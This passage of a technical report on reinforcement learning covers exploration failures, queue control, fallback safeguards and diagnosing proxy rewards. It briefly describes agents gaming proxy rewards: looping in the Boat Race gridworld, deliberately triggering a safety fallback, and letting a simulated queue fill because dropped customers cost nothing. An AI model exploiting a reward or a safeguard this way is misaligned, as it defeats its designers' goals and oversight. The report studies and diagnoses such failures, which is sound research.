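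Its final estimate is −1 half of the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, for an average of −0.25. Each result was a fair sample, but the server gave itself a chance to correct a lucky start and none to correct an unlucky one. (This example is original.)

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, since a cat burnt by a hot stove will avoid cold stoves too. They argue that people and organisations can appear to dislike risk and change simply because they repeat what has worked. This biases them against new options and risky ones, which are more likely to produce a bad result early on.

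The effect weakens if the agent adapts slowly, acts imprecisely or remembers its results less reliably, because it then returns to options it would otherwise have dropped. But for the same reasons, it also persists with options that really are poor. An optimism bonus has a similar drawback, although the bonus shrinks as the agent gathers evidence.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if the learner tries an option less often after poor results instead of avoiding it completely. In the example, suppose the server makes one more trial after a bad first result and three more after a good one. The average estimate is then −0.125, which is closer to the truth but still too low. An agent that occasionally picks actions at random can therefore still underrate an option that gave poor results at first.

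Denrell also shows that most Bayesian learners end up underestimating an option's value, even though they weigh their evidence correctly by the rules of probability.

### When refusing customers ends the learning

A learner that turns customers away can stop getting any evidence. *Learning a Discrete Set of Optimal Allocation Rules in a Queueing System* (Adler, Moharrami and Subramanian, 2022) studies a system with identical servers and no waiting room. Each customer served brings in R and costs c per unit of service time. At a service rate of m, service takes 1/m on average, so the average profit per customer is R − c/m. The best policy is to admit every customer who arrives when a server is free if m is greater than c/R, and to refuse everyone if m is less than c/R.

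The dispatcher does not know m and must estimate it using only the times when customers arrive and the number of servers busy at those moments. The obvious policy treats the latest estimate as exact. While the estimate is above c/R, the dispatcher admits customers, and data from their services corrects any error in the estimate. If the estimate falls below c/R, the dispatcher refuses everyone, so it has no more services to observe and the estimate never changes again.

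An original calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose there is one server, R and c are both 1, and the average service time is 0.5, so each customer brings an average profit of 0.5. To make the problem easier, let the dispatcher time each service directly and admit customers as long as the average service time so far is below 1. The first service has a 13.5 percent chance of taking longer than 1, which would end the learning. The chance x that the running average exceeds 1 at some point is the solution below 1 of x = e^(−2(1 − x)), which is 20.3 percent. About one dispatcher in five therefore ends up refusing customers forever, even though serving them is profitable.

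*Learning-based Optimal Admission Control in a Single Server Queuing System* (Cohen, Subramanian and Zhang, 2022) describes the same problem in a queue where customers can wait. A few very long services at the start can lead a naive dispatcher to estimate that the server is slow and stop admitting customers.

Adler and colleagues avoid the trap by making the dispatcher admit a customer now and then even when, by its estimate, it should refuse. The probability of such a trial decreases towards zero as trials accumulate. They prove that the dispatcher eventually learns the right policy in either case. If admitting is right, the expected number of wrong decisions stays below a fixed limit, as long as the trials do not become rare too quickly. If refusing is right, every trial is a mistake, and their upper limit on the expected number of wrong decisions grows with the logarithm of the number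 of arrivals, or with a power of that logarithm.

How quickly the dispatcher should reduce the trials depends on whether the servers are fast enough to be profitable, which it does not know. In simulations with five servers, frequent trials worked better when the servers were fast enough, and rare trials worked better when they were not. Adler and colleagues suspect that no single method can be best in both cases, but they have not proved it.

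Cohen and colleagues reduce the loss from exploration by exploring only when necessary. Their dispatcher alternates between following its current estimate and admitting customers to gather data, but it skips the data-gathering phase whenever following the estimate has just produced new service times. It therefore adds no exploration while the station is already serving customers, but still admits some occasionally after it has begun refusing everyone. The total loss is again bounded if some admission is worthwhile, and grows slightly faster than a logarithm if refusing everyone is best.

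### A distant reward behind small costs

A dispatcher can recover from a wrong estimate by admitting a few customers. Recovery is much harder when an agent must take a long series of correct actions before it sees any benefit. Deep Sea, the exploration problem in the collection by Osband and colleagues, isolates this difficulty.

A diver starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid, sinks one row per step and moves left or right each time. Each move left gives a reward of 0, and each move right gives a reward of -0.01/N. A diver who moves right at all N steps receives an additional reward of 1, for a total of 0.99. Every other dive totals zero or slightly less.

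The penalties are trivial compared with the treasure, but they are the only rewards the agent receives until it finds the treasure, so it learns to go left. In a grid of N rows, an agent that chooses at random finds the treasure with probability 2^(−N) per dive. Osband and colleagues allow 10,000 dives, in which such an agent would find it about ten times if N is 10. If N is 20, its chance of finding it at all is about 1 percent. With 12 rows, the chance per dive is 1 in 4,096, the same as the chance of a good reputation at a station that always works slowly.

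Osband and colleagues compared A2C, DQN and Bootstrapped DQN on grids of 10 to 50 rows. Only Bootstrapped DQN continued to learn in a reasonable time as the grid grew. It keeps several different estimates of the value of each action and follows one of them for a whole episode. If that estimate is higher for moving right, the agent keeps moving right instead of making a new random choice on every row. They call this *deep exploration*, in which the agent takes an action now to reach a place where it can learn more later.

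Random choices alone do not provide this persistence. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), soft Q-learning, which randomizes its actions without tracking uncertainty, failed to explore large grids. Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess from those that fit the data and acts as if it were true, coped well, as did a related method called K-learning.

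Even a method designed for exploration may do worse when details of the test change. According to *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020), Bootstrapped DQN did much worse on a version of Deep Sea with some randomness in the environment. Only the paper's own method came close to the best possible result both with and without the randomness. Researchers still use Deep Sea to test new methods, and *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) reports solving it on a 30-by-30 grid.

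### When the reward itself calls for caution

More exploration helps in all of these cases because the policy the agent has missed earns more reward than the one it follows. If the reward function penalises an action too heavily, avoiding that action can be optimal under that function, in which case more exploration will not change the outcome.

Suppose the station's designer worries about side effects and adds a penalty for each step of fast service. The following figures are original calculations. Always serving fast earns $0.50 minus the penalty, while always serving slowly earns $0.091. With a penalty of $0.45, always serving fast earns only $0.05, and no fixed mix of fast and slow service earns more than always serving slowly. An optimistic agent would try fast service, discover its effect on reputation and return to slow service, which is correct under the penalized reward. But if the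 true reward doesn't include those side effects, always serving fast is still worth $0.50, and the station loses more than four fifths of that by serving slowly.

The admission problem has a similar threshold. In the example with R = 1, c = 1 and a service rate of 2, the dispatcher should admit everyone. If the reward mistakenly sets c to 3, customers appear profitable only when the service rate exceeds 3, so the best policy under that reward is to refuse everyone. Each trial admission makes the estimate of the service rate more accurate and the dispatcher more certain that it should refuse.

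A penalty can also leave the best policy unchanged but make it harder to find. With a penalty of $0.40, always serving fast earns 0.10, which is still slightly more than slow service earns. But repairing a bad reputation now costs $9.71 in lost reward instead of $4.91, and recovering that loss takes more than 1,000 steps instead of 12. An agent that keeps serving slowly under this reward has failed to explore, but the penalty has made that failure much more likely. Distinguishing this failure from correct optimization of a bad reward requires an experiment that changes only the reward or only the agent's experience.

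### When a trial can do lasting harm

Optimism works at the station because the harm from a trial is small and temporary. The bonus depends on how often the agent has tried an action, not on what the action might do. Suppose the station had a third mode that permanently wrecks the equipment. The three careful agents would never try this mode, but the optimistic agent's estimate for it would also start at the highest possible value, so that agent would eventually try it and earn nothing from then on.

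Dong and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it relies on a policy's *reward averaging time*, which measures how quickly the policy's average reward approaches its long-run value from *any* possible history. A bad reputation lasts for only 12 customers, so a policy of fast service can recover from it. No policy can recover from a wrecked station, so any policy that would otherwise earn something has an infinite averaging time, and the theorem gives no useful bound on regret relative to that policy.

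Many test environments hide this problem because they reset after each attempt. An agent in Deep Sea can take the wrong route thousands of times and lose at most 0.01 each time. The agents in the island gridworld could step into the water more than 100 times while learning, although a real robot would not have survived the first time.

Refusing to experiment is also a poor general answer, because the careful agents lose 0.41 per step for as long as the station operates. A better approach is to give the agent information about danger that it doesn't have to gain by trying things. For example, the island robot can observe its distance from the water, and an engineer could remove the destructive mode from the list of actions. The designer can then limit optimism to trials from which the station can recover.

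An agent that knows the risks may still be less careful than its designer would like. Suppose an untested mode will either raise the average reward permanently from 0.091 to 0.50 or wreck the station, and the agent knows the probability of each. If it maximizes expected average reward, it should accept any risk of ruin up to about 82 percent, because a wrecked station earns 0. A designer who considers that reckless has to add a penalty for ruin to the reward.

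## Queues that grow without limit while the agent explores

A trial of fast service at the station with a reputation cost a little under $5 because the harm soon wore off. A bad trial in a queue with no maximum length can cost far more. As before, the calculations for the single-server queue in this section are original.

Suppose customers arrive at a rate of one per unit of time, the reward is correct, and an untrained agent switches rapidly and at random between speeds of 0.4 and 1.4, spending half its time at each. Its average speed is 0.9, so the queue grows by 0.1 customers per unit of time. After 1,000 units of time, a little over 100 customers are present on average, and the accumulated cost of waiting is more than 50,000. Over the same period, the total cost would have been about 2,857 under the best policy and about 3,900 at a constant speed of 1.4. After 10,000 units, the cost of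 waiting exceeds 5 million. Exploring for ten times as long makes this cost about a hundred times as large because the queue keeps getting longer.

Most gridworlds prevent unlimited losses by resetting. In the AI Safety Gridworlds, an agent that wanders aimlessly can lose at most 100 points in step penalties before the next episode begins. If a simulator emptied the queue every 100 units of time, the same random server would have fewer than 14 customers on average, and fewer than one run in a hundred would end with more than 50. The agent would then learn almost nothing about long queues, and its penalties in training would be far smaller than those from the same exploration at a real service counter.

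Neural networks are also least reliable when queues are long. Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, describe an *extrapolation loop*, in which the agent reaches a queue length it has never seen, its neural network chooses badly, and the queue grows even longer. Resetting the queues breaks the loop in a simulator, but may be very expensive or impossible on a live queuing network.

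Randomness also makes the agent's mistakes harder to detect. In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) studied a server that chooses which of two queues to serve. Serving an empty queue while customers wait in the other is a mistake, but it can look better than serving the right queue, because the queue lengths may stay the same after the mistake, while the right choice may be followed by a failed service and a new arrival. PPO, one of the standard algorithms that Walton and Nicolosi tried, continued to serve an empty queue in about 40 percent of its actions.

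Walton and Nicolosi designed their queue to be stable. Customers arrive at a rate of 0.0400, and the slowest service speed is 0.0417, so no choice of speeds can make the queue grow without limit. An agent can still run it badly, since always using the slowest speed would leave about 24 customers on average, compared with fewer than one at the top speed.

### QGym

In *QGym*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested learning agents on queueing networks that can become unstable. Their simulator jumps from one event to the next, such as an arrival or the end of a service, so it can use any distribution of service times. The agent sees only the time and the queue lengths, and decides which queue each server should serve.

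The 20 test problems include production lines with two to ten stages, a call centre, a data switch and a hospital with 497 beds. Chen and colleagues compared PPO with four classical rules:

- The *cμ rule* serves the queue with the highest product of waiting cost and service rate.
- *MaxWeight* also multiplies this product by the queue's length.
- *Maximum pressure*, or back-pressure, is similar to MaxWeight but takes into account the queue that a customer will join next.
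- The *fluid policy* treats customers as a continuous flow and plans by solving a linear program.

They tested three versions of PPO. The first was unmodified, and the second began by imitating a policy similar to MaxWeight. The third could not assign a server to an empty queue while that server had customers waiting in another queue, because the program sets the probability of choosing an empty queue to zero and rescales the other probabilities. The table shows the average number of customers in five of the 20 problems.

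| Network | Best classical rule | Unmodified PPO | PPO after imitation | PPO without idling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criss-cross, three queues | 15.3 | 8,600 | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| Five-stage line | 49.8 | 27,000 | 135 | 38.7 |
| Ten-stage line | 80.1 | 160,000 | 3,809 | 83.1 |
| Seven-stage line, highly variable service | 100.2 | 65,400 | 3,055 | 118.2 |
| Hospital | 440 | 24,000 | 25,000 | 23,000 |

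Unmodified PPO failed to stabilize any of the 20 networks, and its averages are finite only because the simulations end. Imitation helped a great deal everywhere except in the hospital, but the agents still did worse than the best classical rule. Forbidding idleness made PPO competitive in most networks, but it too failed in the hospital.

Chen and colleagues report that PPO without idling won 77 percent of pairwise comparisons. By the averages in their tables, it beat the four classical rules in 55 of 80 comparisons, or 69 percent, and tied one. It won 36 of 40 comparisons with maximum pressure and the fluid policy, but only 19 of 40 with the cμ rule and MaxWeight. It beat all four rules in four of the 20 problems. They also report larger gains when service times vary more, but in all six of those problems either the cμ rule or MaxWeight did better than PPO. The classical rules do have an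 advantage, because they are given the service rates and PPO is not.

The server that averages 0.9 already works whenever anyone is waiting, so a ban on idleness would not help. It needs a minimum average speed above the arrival rate, which a designer can set only with some knowledge of how fast customers arrive.

### Later results on the same networks

In *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks*, Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026) used QGym to test a simpler learning method. It changes a neural network's parameters slightly at random, simulates the old and new policies, and moves towards the new one if its average cost is lower. It doesn't need to estimate the value of each state, which is hard to learn when there are infinitely many states. A second version tests changes to different parts of the neural network separately.

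All of their agents, including PPO, combined imitation with the ban on idleness. On a nine-stage line, the second version averaged 69.3 customers, compared with 71.1 for PPO and 71.3 for the cμ rule. On a five-stage line with highly variable service, the averages were 67.1, 69.5 and 69.7, in the same order. PPO with only the ban had averaged 81.8 on the same kind of line in QGym, so adding imitation may help, although other training settings also differed. The results slightly overstate the performance of the learning methods because they come from the best policy found during training.

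Wang and colleagues prove that their method converges if back-pressure takes over whenever the total number of customers exceeds a limit. They left this safeguard out of their experiments because the agents were already stable after imitation. The results therefore show only that a good starting policy can keep the queues stable without it.

Stability is harder to guarantee when several queues learn at once. *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* (2026) proves that if each queue's learning algorithm has an average regret that shrinks towards zero, the system is stable when total arrivals are below (1 − λ) times the total service capacity, where λ is the highest arrival rate of any queue. No weaker condition of this form guarantees stability in general. If λ is 0.5, for example, the servers need twice as much capacity as the arrivals would otherwise require.

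### Learning only while the queues are short

A designer who already has a stable policy can restrict learning to situations where mistakes are cheap. Liu, Xie and Modiano (2020), in *RL-QN*, do this in four steps:

1. They choose a limit U and a policy known to keep the network stable, such as always serving the longest queue.
2. In some episodes, the agent acts at random while every queue is within the limit and follows the known policy otherwise. The chance of such an episode falls in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the episode's number.
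3. In the other episodes, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its experience and computes the best policy for a model in which no queue can exceed U.
4. It follows this new policy while the queues are short, and the known policy when they are long.

Nothing resets the queues between episodes. With two queues, the average total length was 2.38 for U = 5 and 2.24 for both U = 10 and U = 20. At U = 8, the average was 23 percent lower than under the known policy. Under several assumptions about the network, Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between this average and the best possible one shrinks almost exponentially as U grows.

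The agent's random episodes become rarer but never stop, so it can recover from early bad luck, unlike the dispatcher that refused everyone. However, it never improves on the known policy for long queues. If the single server has learned the best speeds up to length U and uses a constant speed of 2 beyond it, the average cost rises by 2.5 percent for U = 2 but only 0.6 percent for U = 5, because longer queues are rare. In a busier system, U would have to be higher to keep the increase this small.

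A high limit is practical with two queues, where U = 10 gives 121 combinations of lengths. With ten queues, the same limit gives about 26 billion, too many to solve this way without approximations or special structure. The method also requires the designer to know a stable policy in advance.

### Handing control to a safe fallback

In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) temporarily hand control to a known policy when the system gets into trouble. Their agent distributes requests among ten servers and can send backup copies of slow requests to other servers. Copies can shorten the wait, but too many overload the system.

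The agent is in control while every server's queue is below 100 requests. If any queue reaches 100, a fallback policy sends each new request to the shortest queue, without copies, until all the queues are empty and the agent takes over again. While the fallback is active, the agent receives a penalty of 500 per unit of time, on top of the usual penalty of 1 per unfinished request. Without the extra penalty, an untrained agent would learn to trigger the fallback, because the fallback performs better than the agent's own random choices.

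Mao and colleagues suddenly changed the workload three times. With the fallback, the longest queue stayed below 300 and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds. An agent without the fallback lost control within the first 1 percent of the experiment. The agent with the fallback eventually beat the best fixed rule by 9.8 percent on one workload and 11.5 percent on another.

The penalty can make an agent too cautious. Mao and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if it never enters the unsafe region, but a queue with random arrivals can always exceed any limit. How much this matters depends on the limit. For the single server, we can add a penalty of 500 per unit of time at or above the limit and find the best constant speed, ignoring the takeover itself:

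| Limit | Speed chosen | Increase in true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 customers | 2.00 | Negligible |
| 10 customers | 2.34 | 3% |
| 5 customers | 3.77 | 38% |

With a limit of 5, the agent chooses a service speed that is far too high to avoid a queue only slightly longer than usual. More exploration would not correct this, just as it would not correct the station's penalty on fast service.

The method has another bias towards caution, because standard policy-gradient training has to discard data from periods when the fallback is in control. The agent therefore learns little about managing long queues itself. Mao and colleagues partly counter this by making the agent's choices more random when it triggers the fallback repeatedly after a long quiet period, which suggests that the workload has changed. Wigmore and colleagues also let a stable policy intervene, and prove that the combined policy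 keeps the queues stable.

### Rewarding stability first

Pavse and colleagues wanted an agent that could start from random behaviour without a known stable policy. They add a *stability cost* to the ordinary cost at each step. The stability cost is the change in a measure of congestion, such as the sum of the squared queue lengths. When a queue shrinks from ten to nine, its square falls from 100 to 81, which lowers the cost for that step by 19. If the queue grows to eleven instead, the cost rises by 21. The same changes in a short queue affect the cost much less.

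They also compress the queue lengths before giving them to the neural network, for example by taking the logarithm of the length plus one. Lengths of 10 and 10,000 then become about 2.4 and 9.2, so an unfamiliar length is a less extreme input.

Over a long run, the changes in congestion cancel out except for the difference between the first and last states. Under a stable policy with few extremely long queues, this difference divided by the number of steps approaches zero. Pavse and colleagues prove that the best policy therefore stays the same, much as with the cancelling progress bonuses described earlier. In principle, the agent can learn early that congestion is growing without becoming permanently more cautious.

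The guarantee applies only once the agent accounts for the long run. An agent that plans poorly may still respond too strongly to the immediate signal. If the single server weighs only the effort penalty against the immediate reduction in the squared queue length, its best speed with n customers present is n − ½. With one customer it works at 0.5 instead of 1.43, and with ten it works at 9.5 instead of 3.91.

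In six tests without resets, PPO alone was unstable every time. With a stability cost and compressed queue lengths added, it matched or beat MaxWeight in four of them, even though MaxWeight used partial knowledge of how the network worked. Removing either addition made the results much worse. At very high load, all the methods could become unstable, and nothing in this approach limits the queues while the agent is learning.

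In the variant that measured congestion by total queue length, Pavse and colleagues also changed the objective, because the stability cost was too small compared with the ordinary cost c in the queueing problems. They replaced c with −1/(c + 1), which is nearly the same for a queue of 100 as for one of 1,000. Under this cost, a queue that is empty half the time and has 100 customers the other half scores better than one that always has three. The proof that the best policy stays the same does not cover this replacement.

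### When the simulator drops customers for free

A simulator can also prevent endless growth by limiting the queue's length and dropping customers who arrive when it is full. With room for 20 customers, the random server from the start of this section would have 13.6 on average, which looks merely inefficient. It would also lose 11 percent of its customers, but a cost function based only on waiting and effort would not penalize that loss.

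If there is no penalty for dropping customers, the best policy can be to let the queue fill up. The next table shows the constant speed with the lowest cost in such a simulator, and its cost in the real queue.

| Room for | Speed chosen | Cost in simulator | Cost in real queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 customers | 0.70 | 1.61 | Grows without limit |
| 3 customers | 1.095 | 2.24 | 11.6 |
| 5 customers | 1.70 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
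| 10 customers | 1.98 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The reward is wrong in the same way as when a server could refuse customers without penalty, except that here the simulator refuses them. An agent that chooses 0.70 has learned the simulator's reward correctly, and its policy becomes unstable only when someone removes the limit.

Room for ten is enough here, but not if effort has a higher cost. If the cost of effort is 100m² instead of m², any policy that serves everyone in the real queue has a cost above 100 per unit of time. In a simulator with room for 100, doing nothing has a cost of exactly 100 per unit of time, which is lower than the cost of keeping up with arrivals.

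Liu and colleagues compute their policy in a model that also drops customers at the limit and counts only those still waiting. Their proof avoids the problem by assuming that the best policy in this model shortens long queues. A designer who uses such a model should check this assumption, especially when serving customers carries a large penalty.

Penalizing each dropped customer can remove the incentive, but the right penalty depends on the queue's limit. With room for two customers, a penalty of 7.8 restores the best constant speed of 2. A penalty of 100 makes the server work at 5.3, which raises the cost in the real queue from 3 to 5.5. With room for 20, the same penalty has almost no effect on the best speed, because the queue hardly ever fills when the server works at 2.

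## Telling a wrong reward from a failure to explore

When an agent manages a server and the server runs slowly, we can't tell just by watching whether the agent's reward is wrong or the agent has explored too little. In a toy environment, however, we can retrain the same agent with a different reward and compute what a perfect learner would have done.

### Four policies, one score

The basic experiment compares four policies in the same environment:

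| | Using the true reward | Using the proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solved exactly | True optimum | Proxy optimum |
| Learned from experience | Learned on true | Learned on proxy |

The researcher scores all four on the true reward. The two learned policies must have the same algorithm, starting point and training time, so that only the reward differs.

Most studies fill in part of this table. Pan and colleagues trained agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward, which fills the bottom right cell. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward, which completes the bottom row. Karwowski and colleagues' experiments belong in the top row. They used dynamic programming with known transition probabilities, so a failure to explore cannot explain the falls in true reward.

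Relative value iteration is a standard way to fill in the top row for average reward. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1963 method by White. It starts with a value of zero for every state. In each round, a state's new value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, using the action that makes this sum largest. The method then subtracts the value of one fixed reference state from every state's value, which stops the values from growing without limit. The amount subtracted approaches the best possible average reward. Running the method once with each reward gives both exact policies. A queue needs a maximum length for this calculation, so it is worth doubling that length to check that the answer stays the same.

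### Splitting the loss

Write J for the true cost, so lower is better. Adding and subtracting the cost of the proxy optimum splits the total loss of the policy learned on the proxy into two parts:

J(learned on proxy) − J(true optimum) = [J(proxy optimum) − J(true optimum)] + [J(learned on proxy) − J(proxy optimum)].

The first bracket is the *reward loss*, the true reward lost by optimizing the proxy perfectly. It cannot be negative, because no policy gets more true reward than the true optimum. The second bracket is the *learning difference*. It can have either sign, because the learned policy may well beat the proxy optimum on the true reward, even though it cannot do so on the proxy.

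The single-server queue with waiting weighted at 1/25 shows how much this matters. These figures are original calculations, and they consider only constant speeds.

| Policy | Speed | Proxy cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 2 | 2.04 | 3.0 |
| Learned on proxy | 1.5 | 1.58 | 3.5 |
| Proxy optimum | 1.2 | 1.40 | 6.2 |

A learner stuck at 1.5 has a total loss of 0.5, the sum of a reward loss of 3.2 and a learning difference of −2.7. The total looks minor because poor learning offsets most of the damage that the reward can do. Improving the training lowers the proxy cost by 0.18 and raises the true cost by 2.7.

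The split doesn't show why the learner stopped at 1.5, because the same behaviour and the same split can have different causes that need different remedies. Telling these causes apart requires the remaining cell of the table, the policy learned on the true reward. If the agent has only tried speeds of 1.5 and 4, it picks 1.5 under either reward, so correcting the reward changes nothing until the agent also tries other speeds. If the agent instead starts at 2 and adjusts its speed slowly, it stays at 2 under the true reward but drifts down to 1.5 by the end of training under the proxy. In that case, correcting the reward would have prevented the whole loss.

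The split also depends on which policies are included in the comparison. The best rule that adjusts speed to queue length has a cost of 2.857. Compared with that rule, the learner at 1.5 loses a further 0.143 because it can use only one speed. If several policies are optimal under the proxy, the reward loss has no single value. In the Boat Race gridworld, racing properly and going back and forth earn the same proxy reward, so the reward loss is either zero or very large, depending on which policy the exact method returns. The researcher should report the whole range of possible losses.

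### When the correct reward is harder to learn

A control agent trained on the true reward will not always succeed. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that it can stall for an arbitrarily long time even when an agent trained on a wrong reward does not.

In their example, the agent chooses one output from a list. The best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. The agent learns by policy gradient. In the simplest version, an output's score, which determines its probability, changes at a rate equal to

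(its current probability) × (its reward − the current average reward).

Suppose the best output starts with a probability of 0.1 percent and the mediocre one with 10 percent. The average reward is then about −0.82, and by this report's own calculation the mediocre output's score rises 89 times as fast as the best one's. Soon the agent chooses the mediocre output almost every time. Learning then nearly stops, because the average reward is close to 0.8, which leaves the mediocre output with almost no advantage, and the best output is too rare for its own advantage to have much effect.

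If the designer wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, this trap disappears and the agent goes straight to the best output. The best output is the same under both rewards, so the reward loss is zero, and the error only makes that output easier to reach.

Shang and colleagues used exact gradients, which include every output's contribution, so the stall did not come from a lack of samples. The slope agent at the station with a reputation fails in the same way, even though it measures the slope correctly. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) similarly concludes that noisy gradient estimates are not necessarily the main obstacle for neural-network policies, because the reward landscape is itself difficult.

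In a toy environment, the researcher can compute the exact gradient and train with it. If the agent then succeeds, noise in the gradient estimates was the problem. If it still stalls, the researcher can next try a different starting policy, such as one that nearly always serves fast at the station.

The effect also appears outside toy problems. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once in its answers. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for each constraint could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it met both let it learn both. In some other cases with one easy constraint, though, the model learned quickly from partial rewards and failed without them.

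### Did the agent ever see anything better?

An agent can perform poorly because it never found good behaviour, in which case it needs more exploration, or because it found good behaviour but did not keep it. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) separates these cases by comparing the final policy with the best experience collected during training. In a deterministic environment, this is the best single episode, which the agent could repeat by replaying its actions. In a stochastic environment, it is the average of the top 5 percent of episodes. A large gap suggests that the agent found better behaviour but failed to learn from it, while a small gap suggests that it never found anything better.

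Across a range of games and control tasks, the agent's best experience was typically two to three times as good as its learned policy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a standard example of difficult exploration, the learned policy scored close to zero although training had produced many better episodes. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised the scores but also widened the gap between the best experience and the policy. But part of this gap can come from the agent's random actions. In a simplified version of *Breakout*, turning these off brought the policy close to its best experience.

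Luck can also produce a gap. If we divide the history of the optimally run queue into periods of one unit of time, the station is empty throughout about 16 percent of them (an original calculation), so the best 5 percent all have zero cost. The average cost is 2.86, so Berseth's measure would show a gap of 2.86 even though the server cannot improve. Longer periods reduce this error, and in a solvable queue the researcher can avoid it by computing the long-run cost of every policy the agent tried.

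The comparison can also point to a wrong reward when it is made under both rewards. Suppose a server starts at speed 2 and ends at 1.2 after training on the proxy. Its final speed is the best it tried according to the proxy, but training moved it away from an earlier speed that scores 3.2 higher on the true reward. The server that tried only 1.5 and 4 has no gap under either reward, yet the exact solution shows that better speeds exist.

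### Supplying the missing experience

A more direct test is to give the agent the experience it lacks. In a simulator, the researcher can start some episodes in states the agent never reached and make it try each action there. If this corrects the policy while the reward stays the same, missing experience was at least part of the cause.

For the station with a reputation, the restart has to set the record of the last 12 services as well as whether a customer is present. An agent that starts with a good reputation can discover that fast service earns more under the correct reward. Under the mistaken penalty of $0.45 on fast service, slow service would still earn more. Agents with either reward might serve slowly before the test, but only the one with the correct reward has a reason to switch to fast service afterwards.

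In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) extended this idea to the other parts of a learning algorithm. They took eight small problems with known solutions and replaced parts of Q-learning with exact versions. One variant updates every state-action pair using the true transition probabilities, which removes sampling error and gaps in experience. Another learns from samples, and a third also stores past experience, much as DQN does. To study the effect of the neural network, they varied its size and compared it with a lookup table.

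Small networks did worse, and often fell well short of the best solution they could represent. Large networks had little trouble, and the estimates grew without limit in only 0.9 percent of experiments. Training on a broad range of states and actions generally worked better than training on a narrow one. A poor policy can therefore result from a network that is too small, even when the reward is right and the data are complete.

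Starting equally often in every state has a drawback in queues, because many states hardly matter. Rebuffi and colleagues analysed a processor that can hold a limited number of jobs, each with a deadline. They proved a limit on regret that does not depend on the number of states, S, because the agent rarely visits the states that are hard to reach, and those states contribute little to its reward. Standard theory suggests that learning should be extremely slow, because the time needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect grows at least as fast as S^(S−2), even under the fastest policy.

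Which states matter depends on the policy, though. In the single-server queue, a server at speed 2 has 20 or more customers about one millionth of the time. At speed 1.1, it has that many about 15 percent of the time. Restarts with long queues therefore teach a good server almost nothing useful but may help a slow one recover. (These are original calculations.)

### Regret and learning time

The final score doesn't show how the agent reached it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes *simple regret*, the shortfall of the policy an agent has after training, from *cumulative regret*, which includes the losses during training. An agent that explores heavily and then finds the optimum has no simple regret but may have large cumulative regret.

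The slope of cumulative regret, measured against the best constant speed under each reward, helps to separate a wrong reward from a failure to explore. For the server that has settled at 1.2, regret under the proxy has stopped growing, so the server has nothing left to learn from that proxy, but regret under the true reward grows by 3.2 per unit of time. For the server at 1.5, regret grows by 0.18 per unit of time under the proxy and by 0.5 under the true reward, so learning is incomplete on top of the wrong reward.

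Short runs can mislead because queues usually start empty. A server that always works at speed 2 has an average cost 0.143 per unit of time higher than that of the optimal rule, but starting with no customers lowers its total cost by 4 compared with starting in the steady state. By this original calculation, its expected regret against the long-run optimum stays negative for about the first 28 units of time.

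Results at the end of a long run can hide how poorly a method performed while it was learning. Freund, Lykouris and Weng (2023), in *The Transient Cost of Learning in Queueing Systems*, simulated a queue whose controller must discover which of five servers is fastest. In each period, a customer arrives with probability 0.45, and the fastest server finishes a job with probability 0.55. Two learning methods ended with indistinguishable queue lengths, but one let the queue grow much longer early on. Freund and colleagues therefore measure how much not knowing the service rates increases the average queue length, taking the largest increase over all periods that begin at the start of the run. They prove that with K servers and a gap of ε between the best service rate and the arrival rate, this increase can be at least of order K/ε for any learning method, while the steady-state queue under the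 best policy is only of order 1/ε. A high early peak in queue length followed by flat regret comes from exploration, so changing the reward's weights is the wrong response.

Making the problem larger can also help tell the two apart. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) shows that without deep exploration, the expected learning time in its example grows in proportion to 2^N, where N is the size of the problem. An agent is therefore probably exploring at random if it succeeds on small versions of a task like Deep Sea but fails abruptly on larger ones, and doubling the training time raises the largest size it can solve by only about one. With a wrong reward, the agent typically reaches the best proxy score at every size but still has a poor true score. However, size can also change which policy the proxy favours. In the three-state world, a smaller reward error becomes disastrous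 when the wait for the goal is longer. The researcher therefore has to solve the proxy again at each size.

### How many runs are enough

Exploration failures often depend on luck, so a single run is weak evidence. In the earlier admission problem, 20.3 percent of dispatchers stop admitting profitable customers forever. A researcher would see no such dispatcher in four runs 40 percent of the time, and none in 20 runs about 1 percent of the time. If every run succeeds, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 53 percent after four runs and 14 percent after 20. (These are original calculations.) Berseth's experiments used four random seeds each, which is enough to show a large gap between averages but not to estimate how often an agent gets stuck.

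The results of individual runs matter as much as their average. If some runs find the right policy under a given reward and others don't, chance during learning must play a part. If all the runs fail, the reward may be wrong, or the task may be too hard for the agent to explore, as with a large Deep Sea grid.

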